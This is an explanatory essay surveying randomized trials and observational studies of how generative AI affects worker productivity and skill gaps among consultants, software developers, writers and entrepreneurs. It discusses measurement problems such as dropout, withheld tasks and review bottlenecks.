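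Losing half of the sample could bias the results if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Most dropouts left before starting, and dropout rates were similar in the two groups, though ChatGPT users were slightly more likely to finish. Wiles and colleagues therefore estimated how large the gains would be if the extra finishers had been the strongest or the weakest in their group. The gains were still 47 to 56 points on coding, 19 to 20 on statistics, and 16 to 20 on prediction. The bigger limitation is that everyone had volunteered for a study of AI, and volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

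The earlier version also splits the results by how much coding the consultants had done before. On the statistics task, competent coders beat people who had never coded by 24 points without ChatGPT but by only 8 with it, so ChatGPT substituted for coding experience. On the coding task, their lead fell from 15 points to 11, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On the prediction task, coding experience made almost no difference without ChatGPT, but competent coders led by about 14 points with it. That change is also too imprecise to be sure of, but if it's real, ChatGPT complemented coding experience on the task where, according to BCG, it needed the most guidance. BCG suggests that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check.

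The trial doesn't measure how consultants with ChatGPT compare with data scientists who also have it, because the data scientists worked without it. An employer who can give ChatGPT to everyone needs that comparison. On the coding task, competent coders gained about 51 points from ChatGPT, nearly as many as people who had never coded (55). Data scientists might have gained too, and their lead over the consultants might then have stayed wide.

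### The questions without ChatGPT

After the tasks, the consultants answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning, and were told not to use ChatGPT. In this small withdrawal test, the ChatGPT group and the control group did about equally well. On a question about filtering data in Python, 35 percent of the control group answered correctly, and the ChatGPT group's result was almost identical. The two largest differences were on machine learning questions, where the ChatGPT group did 5 points better on one and 7.5 points worse on another. Neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

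The test would have missed a modest amount of learning. Ninety-one percent of the control group got the probability question right, which left little room to improve. The consultants had practised for three hours at most and didn't know a test was coming. The control group had been practising too, with other resources, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned the same amount. BCG reports one piece of evidence against this: people who had done the coding task scored no better than people who hadn't. The earlier version concluded that "little to no knowledge is retained", while the current one reports only no evidence of lasting knowledge. The weaker claim fits the data better. Withdrawal tests after weeks or months of use, including trials with apprentices, have a better chance of detecting learning.

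Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. On the four that it couldn't solve, the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 points higher than the control group's. This and the prompt-trained group's poor results on the brand case suggest that a little training and practice can make people trust a model more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

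### One person with AI and two people without it

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) included work with a colleague in their experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Between May and July 2024, they ran one-day online workshops at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, where 826 employees developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. The analysis covers 791 of them. Co-author Ethan Mollick's post about the working paper on his blog One Useful Thing, also titled *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gives an earlier count of 776.

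The participants worked on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early product teams at the company usually do. Expert graders scored the 550 proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

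The scores below are in standard deviations, with zero as the average for people working alone without AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above about 64 percent of theirs.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| What the second person adds | 0.25 | 0.02 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The last row is more informative about substitution, because it applies the cross-effect test to the colleague. A second person raised the quality of the proposal by 0.25 without AI and by almost nothing with it. The cross-effect is the difference, −0.23. By this estimate, GPT-4 substituted for the colleague on average quality, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 0.32 either way, so the trial can't rule out that a colleague added just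 as much with AI as without it.

The content of the proposals is consistent with substitution. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose market ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, so each group proposed some of what the other would have proposed.

Other results suggest that working with a colleague still had benefits. About 15 percent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth overall, compared with about 8 percent from individuals with AI and 6 percent from individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI is borderline significant (p = 0.06). Participants also had to write five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The ideas that AI users chose were still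 better, because their ideas were better to begin with.

Some participants in the trial developed products as a core part of their job, and others did so only occasionally. Working alone without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.01 and −0.01. With AI, the experienced group scored 0.44 and the others 0.32. The gap grew from 0.02 to about 0.13, so if anything GPT-4 complemented experience in product development, though this estimate is even less precise than the one for the colleague.

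It's unclear how much of the work the participants did themselves. For many AI users, more than 75 percent of the final text came from the model, and their proposals were more than twice as long as those from people without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* didn't test GPT-4 alone, and the model might have scored nearly as well with a single careful prompt. The paper points out that people may have put a lot of thought into their prompts and checking the replies, which a count of copied sentences would miss.

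### The user's skill and the absent colleague's skill

These results are easier to interpret if the production function also includes c, the skill of a colleague who could do part of the work, so that output is Y = f(s, c, A). The function then has two cross-effects, one for each person's skill, and they can have opposite signs. A better model may raise the value of the user's skill, s, while lowering the value of the colleague's. Both estimates from the Procter & Gamble trial have these signs, but neither is precise.

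In the data-science trial, c is the skill of the data scientist. BCG notes that consultants usually knew how to clean data with other software, so they could recognise a correct result even though they couldn't write the Python to produce it. Without ChatGPT, they completed only a little of the task, and with ChatGPT they completed most of it. ChatGPT therefore probably made their knowledge of data more valuable and reduced the number of projects limited by a lack of people who can write simple Python. This is an inference, because Wiles and colleagues didn't vary how much the consultants knew about cleaning data.

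The first BCG trial included no specialists, but an executive at a large footwear company told the researchers that the trial's shoe tasks almost exactly matched the company's own process for developing a product. A consultant with GPT-4 was therefore doing work that a client might otherwise give to its own designers and marketing staff. The trial compared consultants only with other consultants, so it can't show whether the client would need fewer designers and marketers.

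Whether GPT-4 complements or replaces skill depends on whose skill the researchers measure. A manager at BCG could be right to see the data-science results as a reason to give consultants more varied work, and a junior data scientist could also be right to see them as a threat. The harm to the data scientist might be smaller than the scores suggest, because someone has to check the consultants' work. Wiles and colleagues recommend that teams include a person with a deep understanding of data science to do this. Firms that follow this advice may need less of the data scientist's skill at writing code and more of the skill at finding mistakes, but none of the three trials measured how well the specialists did as reviewers.

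All three trials used versions of GPT-4 from between April 2023 and July 2024, and models have since become much more capable. This matters most for the data-science trial, whose designers chose tasks that ChatGPT couldn't finish by itself. If a current model can finish them from the instructions alone, BCG would no longer need a consultant to guide it, and the model could replace the consultant's skill as well as the data scientist's.

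## Software developers

Software developers took up AI tools early, and their work leaves detailed records. They save small changes to a program as commits, then submit each finished piece of work as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. Researchers can count and time these steps, so studies of developers can follow the work up to the software's release, which is further than the customer-support and consulting trials went.

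### Three company trials of a coding assistant

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer separately tested GitHub Copilot before deciding how widely to use it. At the time, Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Management Science*, combined the three companies' data on 4,867 developers.

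Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers from September 2022. Accenture offered it to 61 percent of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023. The manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in autumn 2023 in random order, with some teams getting it six weeks before others.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5 percent. A comparison of all developers with and without the offer would therefore mostly compare people who weren't using Copilot. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in usage. Over the first 29 weeks, Microsoft developers with the offer completed 3.9 percent more pull requests than the control group. Their figures imply that the offer raised the share using Copilot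 by about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks, so the gain among developers who used it because of the offer was about 22 percent (3.9 ÷ 0.18). This assumes that the offer didn't affect the output of developers who ignored it.

The main estimate, which gives more weight to the weeks in which usage differed most, is a 26 percent increase in pull requests per week, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The estimates for each company were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is distinguishable from zero. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after a large layoff. That trial's estimate was −39 percent, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the average to 21 percent.

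Only Microsoft supplied data on how long developers had been there and how senior they were. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median in three ways:

| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds (test runs of the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tenure | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer tenure | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior | +7% | +16% | +13% |
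| Less productive before the trial | +33% | +28% | +30% |
| More productive before the trial | +24% | +14% | +18% |

The less experienced group gained more in every comparison, as in customer support, but none of the differences is statistically significant (p-values from 0.13 to 0.77). The sample of nearly five thousand developers was large enough to detect an average gain, but not to show which group gained more.

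Offering Copilot to staff, as opposed to their using it, had significantly different effects by tenure, raising pull requests by 15 percent among newer staff and lowering them by 5 percent among longer-serving staff. But newer staff were also more likely to take up Copilot and keep using it, so this difference reflects both how much the tool helps and how many people use it.

Even with precise estimates, the table would be hard to read as a measure of skill. The split by earlier output comes closest to measuring skill, and it shows the smallest difference in pull requests. Senior developers also spend more of their time on work other than writing code, including reviewing their colleagues' pull requests. If juniors with Copilot submit 40 percent more pull requests, seniors may have less time to write their own. The trial can't be used to test this, but it would make Copilot look less useful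 to seniors than it is when they write code.

Another weakness of counting pull requests is that a tool can change what they contain. For example, developers might split the same work into smaller pieces. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved about 10 percent more of the pull requests they looked at, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by about 17 percent.

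### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

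Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time and recorded their screens.

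Such a small trial was feasible because a coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. If the trial had instead split the developers into two groups of eight, one or two unusually fast people could have decided the result. Because every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, the trial mostly compares each developer's times with and without AI. The tasks with AI took 34 percent longer in the raw data, but they happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for the forecast times, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

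The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. After finishing the 246 tasks, they still thought AI had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had forecast a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spending about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. And the AI had no access to the unwritten conventions that the developers had learned over the years. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share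 prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle.

Some of the other explanations look weak. Developers used AI without permission in only 3 of 54 recordings, and those who normally worked in a similar editor slowed down about as much as the rest. The evidence was unclear for nine explanations, including the possibility that developers accepted slower work because AI made it less tiring. That would be a benefit that task times don't measure.

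AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew more about, which is the trial's most relevant result for skill. By the cross-effect test, this would mean that the AI substituted for knowledge of the project, though in an odd way, since it reduced the experts' advantage by slowing them down rather than by helping anyone else catch up. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons of this sort, and they think AI may well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects. The trial also included no novices, so it can't show what happened to the skill gap.

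A separate preliminary test came close to providing a model-alone baseline. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for tasks in several of these projects without a developer, but they omitted documentation or tests, or did not follow the project's formatting rules. At that time, developers contributed largely by knowing what else the project required. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 19 percent figure applies to old tools, and METR expected even then that later tools might speed up the same developers.

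### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR tried to measure the change with a second trial, which began in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026), published in February, reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

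METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too small. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said that some tasks take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and that being randomly assigned to do one of those without AI would be painful.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves little time on six of them and a lot on the other four.

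| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 24 | 21.6 | 10% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 16 | 4 | 75% |
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | 36% |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, a large enough trial will show a saving of 36 percent. If the developer holds back the four that suit AI, the trial will show a saving of 10 percent. Randomizing by coin flip still gives the right figure for the six submitted tasks, but that figure understates the saving across all ten.

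Developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to give it up for half of their tasks, so they don't join a study that requires this. Some of those who did join left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the harder tasks, the ones they finished without AI were easier, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also had trouble reporting their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

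METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but interviews and surveys persuaded METR that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023 and ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access.

Whether withheld tasks bias the result depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that they can, since its developers were wrong even about the direction of the average effect. TFD (2026) tested this with METR's data in a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time by 12 percent on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest. So the forecasts seem to be somewhat informative, but much less than the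 developers' enthusiasm suggests. TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20 percent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones that gained most. This estimate is rough and deliberately leans towards large effects, but it can't account for gains bigger than any in the data, such as a task falling from 20 hours to 2.

This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because developers assigned to the no-AI group give up the same benefit that the trial is meant to measure. A developer who would lose ten minutes without AI will take part for a modest fee, but one who would lose a week might not do so for any fee METR can afford.

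Dropout could also distort estimates of the skill gap. If novices leave first because they can no longer manage without AI, the trial will understate how much AI narrows the gap. If experts who run several agents at once leave first, it will understate how much experts gain. METR's data are not enough to determine which of these happened.

METR has considered several redesigns. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to stick to the rules. Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit, but fewer would agree to it, and the trial could no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, but they may be less realistic. In an earlier lab trial of Copilot, developers built a simple web server in less than half the usual time, a much larger gain than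 the 26 percent in the three companies. METR could also compare two models with each other, as it did in November 2026, so that nobody has to work without AI.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Developers in METR's second trial also said they now chose different kinds of work because of AI. How much AI speeds them up therefore depends on which tasks we count. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they would have done before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now, compared with doing that same work without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth.

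METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and divides the time equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document or a pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but not for a document. The engineer still divides the day equally, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

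The old work, four documents and four pull requests, took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33 percent. The new work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50 percent. The gain in value depends on how the engineer trades off documents against pull requests. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the two quantities, in which case it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, an increase of 41 percent.

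In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after it. The three measures then spread much further apart:

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

If people choose their tasks well, uplift on old tasks is always the lowest measure and uplift on new tasks is always the highest. Uplift on old tasks ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI speeds up, while uplift on new tasks counts the full time saved on work that people would never have done without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this for cases in which doubling all the work doubles its value. The proof also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial suggests that they often don't, in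 which case the order could change.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. One *Formal Uplift* researcher began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months and now takes minutes, which is an enormous uplift on new tasks. But the researcher had hardly ever built personal apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much.

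Cadillac tasks can also make AI look better at closing the skill gap than it is. Suppose an app would take a novice 400 hours without AI and an expert 40, and either can now make it in one hour with AI. The uplift is 400-fold for the novice and 40-fold for the expert, and the novice has caught up completely. But if the app is nearly worthless, neither has gained much. The consultants who wrote Python in the second BCG trial were also doing tasks they wouldn't normally do, so measuring time saved would have had the same problem. The trial avoided it by scoring the quality of their work against the data scientists'.

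The tasks in METR's own trials fall somewhere between old and new, because the developers chose them knowing that AI existed but that they might have to work without it.

The distinction helps to explain why developers report much larger gains than trials find. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that their recent tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. On one of these questions, respondents put the multiple at 1.3 for a year earlier and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

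Even the most optimistic end of the interval for the returning developers, a 38 percent time saving, means working only 1.6 times as fast. The survey's respondents had somewhat newer tools, and many were probably thinking of new tasks, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But there are good reasons to think the survey's answers are too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen. METR examined seven people who reported tenfold gains on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

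Asking about value is better than asking about speed, but respondents still have to imagine a month of work without AI, which fewer and fewer of them have experienced recently. The survey also did not test anyone's skill. People who used AI more and had used it for longer reported larger gains, which could mean that practice increases the gains or just that satisfied users keep using AI.

### From written code to finished software

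The measures so far are all of individual developers, but companies care about whether they finish more software, and those gains are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, assuming that their output would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long legal and security checks take. This is plausible, but a well-run firm may be quicker both at procurement and at building software.

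Assistants that suggest code had small effects. Agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less supervision, raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. But the number of work items that firms completed and put into use rose by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. To check whether the items had become bigger, they predicted how long an engineer would need for each, and found no change.

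The extra code was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Total employment at the firms didn't change significantly, but they may still have hired fewer juniors.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each person who took up a tool with a similar person from one year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from suggested lines to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits, worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Adoption wasn't random, so some of the gains may come from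 people taking up AI just as they got busier, although the researchers matched on earlier activity to limit this.

### Why a bottleneck can make reviewers more valuable

Faster code writing can make a reviewer's skill more valuable. Suppose a team writes 40 pull requests a week and has five reviewers who can each handle 10. Replacing one reviewer with a better one who can handle 14 adds nothing, because the team already reviews all 40. If agents raise the team's output to 60 pull requests, the original reviewers can handle only 50, and the better reviewer adds 4 more a week. Because the AI increases the gain from reviewing skill, it complements that skill by the cross-effect test, even if it substitutes for skill at writing code.

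In this example the two inputs can't replace each other at all. Demirer and colleagues allow for some replacement, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the code arriving from AI and the human effort needed at the next stage is 0.25, which is very low. In the two-input formula from earlier, with equal weights and one unit of each input, extra human effort initially adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Doubling the code raises output by only 21 percent, but it raises that rate to about 1.08. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26 percent, because somebody still has to check it.

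The argument assumes that a skilled reviewer does more reviewing per hour, which seems reasonable. A skilled reviewer also catches mistakes that others miss, and this matters more if AI-written code needs more correction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers attributed their heavier reviewing load partly to the number and size of pull requests, and partly to submitters who took too little responsibility for what the AI had written.

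The extra value could disappear in several ways. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so reviewing may not stay scarce. Models could also write code that needs less checking, or do the checking themselves. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers behind the GitHub study expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

Firms can also reduce human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Code that people later had to undo or fix would be the clearest sign of damage, and the researchers interpret their data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. AI-written pull requests still took about 20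 percent longer to get from the first human review to being merged. The company's response suggests that a firm values reviewers' skill highly only while it believes that skipping review would hurt it more than waiting. If problems surface slowly, firms might learn too late that they were wrong to skip it.

Two large studies using different data both found the bottleneck, which is fairly good evidence for it. They offer only indirect evidence that it has made skilled reviewers more valuable, because neither compared good reviewers with poor ones. Researchers could test this directly by rating reviewers, then giving agents to some teams at random and checking whether the quality and quantity of finished software came to depend more on the reviewers' skill.

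## What a narrower gap between weak and strong workers shows

Inexperienced call-centre agents gained much more from AI than veterans did, and trials with consultants and software developers gave weaker signs of the same pattern. This skill compression is the usual result in other jobs too. Benzell and Myers list ten experiments that compared stronger and weaker workers in the same job. The gap between them narrowed in seven: advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and competitive debating.

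The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the count of seven to three suggests. In the coding trials, none of the differences between junior and senior developers' gains from the tool was statistically significant, and the consulting result relied partly on comparing people with their own earlier scores. The more basic difficulty is that a narrower gap is hard to interpret even when the evidence for it is good.

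### Professionals who pasted in the answer

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the earliest trials, which ran in January and February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The control group signed up for an unrelated document editor so that both groups had the same extra step. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

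The ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the control group, and their average grade was 4.5, compared with 3.8. In the control group, people who scored a point higher than others on the first task scored about 0.41 points higher on the second. In the ChatGPT group, this advantage was 0.14 points. Its members with low first grades gained one or two points, while those with high first grades kept about the same grade but finished ten minutes sooner.

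Most people who used ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment wrote very little themselves. Thirty-three percent of users reported submitting its first answer unedited, and 53 percent reported editing it. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text, and most spent two minutes or less. Spending longer didn't lead to a better grade. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark ChatGPT's own answers. The people who used it scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone, so the joint gain was about zero.

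Eighty percent of the ChatGPT group used the tool, and people with high and low first grades were equally likely to do so. If the users' own skill had stopped mattering and the other 20 percent had worked as usual, the advantage of a higher first grade would have fallen from 0.41 to about 0.08 (0.2 × 0.41). The observed advantage was 0.14, well within the margin of error of that figure. So the gap probably narrowed mainly because most people handed in text from the same source.

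Noy and Zhang warn that the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because they were short, didn't depend on precise facts and needed no knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge. Noy and Zhang expected ChatGPT to complement people's skills more in real jobs than it had in the experiment.

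### The gap between more and less educated people

People in the same job have usually passed similar hiring filters, so a trial inside one firm is weak evidence about gaps in the wider population. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an online experiment in Argentina with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished school but completed less than half of a further degree, while the 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half.

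Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a table and a figure. They had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could chat with an assistant running on GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded each reply ten times, and Cruces and colleagues averaged the scores. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9.

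The scores below are in standard deviations, with the average for less educated people without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.41 |

The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining gap is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.11). Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. The gap in speed may have grown, though. The more educated group finished about 0.25 minutes sooner without AI and 0.8 minutes sooner with it, but neither difference is statistically significant.

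Cruces and colleagues also found that pasting was common. Of the assistant's users, 64 percent included its text in full in their replies, and less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. Both groups sent almost three messages on average, but the more educated users gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem and what to put in the reply. This difference in instructions might explain the remaining gap, but it is only a correlation because the experiment didn't randomise how people wrote their prompts.

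Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the problem's root cause to the boss and answered two multiple-choice questions about it, all without AI. The more educated group led by 0.30 standard deviations among people who had worked without the assistant and by 0.20 among those who had used it. Less educated people scored 0.17 standard deviations higher if they had used the assistant, which is statistically significant, but the change in the gap is not significant (p = 0.40). So AI nearly closed the gap in the finished work, but it isn't clear that it narrowed the gap in what people could explain a few minutes later.

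The follow-up asked only about the problem people had just worked on, so it doesn't measure whether anyone became better at solving business problems. The gains came entirely from the question about the problem's cause, which a person could answer by remembering what the assistant wrote. In the latest version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues also divide the assistant's users by how much help they got from it and how much effort they put in. People who got a lot of help did well on the task whatever their own effort, but they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. Since people chose how hard to work, those who worked hard may have done better because they were more capable or motivated.

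### Kenyan businesses, where the gap widened

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern among small business owners. They gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. Otis and colleagues measured performance with an index of self-reported revenue and profits, using three surveys before introducing the adviser and four in the two months after.

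The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Among owners who started below the median, though, performance fell by 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to −0.03), a loss of about 8 percent in money terms. Among those above the median, it rose by 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15 percent, but this gain is less certain than the loss because its interval includes zero. The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and reports only that stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

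To explain the split, Otis and colleagues first checked whether stronger and weaker owners had asked the adviser different questions. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and got similar advice. A classifier trained on their messages identified which group an owner belonged to with 49 percent accuracy, no better than chance. The owners differed in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely to report advertising or cutting prices than weaker owners without it, 39 percent of whom did so. Stronger owners described changes that fitted their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

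This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect on revenue and profits, because Otis and colleagues looked for it after seeing the results. They found no clear pattern in the questions they planned in advance, which covered topics such as management practices and innovation. The data also don't show that the price cuts caused the losses.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the research team in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contrasts running a business with narrow tasks such as drafting an email, where people can often use the AI's output almost as it is. A business owner has to choose among suggestions of mixed quality. If an AI adviser makes four suggestions that would change profits by −10, 0, 5 and 15 percent, an owner who picks one at random gains 2.5 percent on average, and an owner who can spot the best one gains 15. An owner drawn to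 the most familiar idea, such as a discount, might lose 10. On this account the adviser complements business judgment, because judgment is worth more when there are more suggestions to choose from.

### How one tool can narrow the gap and then widen it

*The Economist* suggested in June 2025 that AI helps weaker workers with simple tasks and stronger workers with complex ones. In Benzell and Myers's model, by contrast, who benefits depends on how good the tool is relative to each worker, and on whether people who are good at one part of the job are also good at the rest. It doesn't depend on how complex the work is or how skilled the workforce is overall.

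They treat a job as two tasks, both of which contribute to the output. In the simplest version, a worker with skills L₁ and L₂ produces

Y = √(L₁ × L₂).

A tool can do task 1 at level A. Workers delegate task 1 to the tool if it does the task better than they do, so output becomes √(max(L₁, A) × L₂).

Suppose the strong worker has a skill of 4 at task 1 and 9 at task 2, and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2.25. Without a tool, the strong worker produces √36 = 6 and the weak worker produces √2.25 = 1.5. A tool of level 4 is no better at task 1 than the strong worker, so the strong worker's output stays at 6. The weak worker delegates task 1 to the tool and produces √(4 × 2.25) = 3. With a tool of level 16, both workers delegate task 1. The strong worker then produces √(16 × 9) = 12 and the weak worker produces √(16 × 2.25) = 6.

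| | No tool | Task-1 tool at level 4 | Task-1 tool at level 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong worker's output | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Weak worker's output | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Gap | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Ratio | 4 | 2 | 2 |

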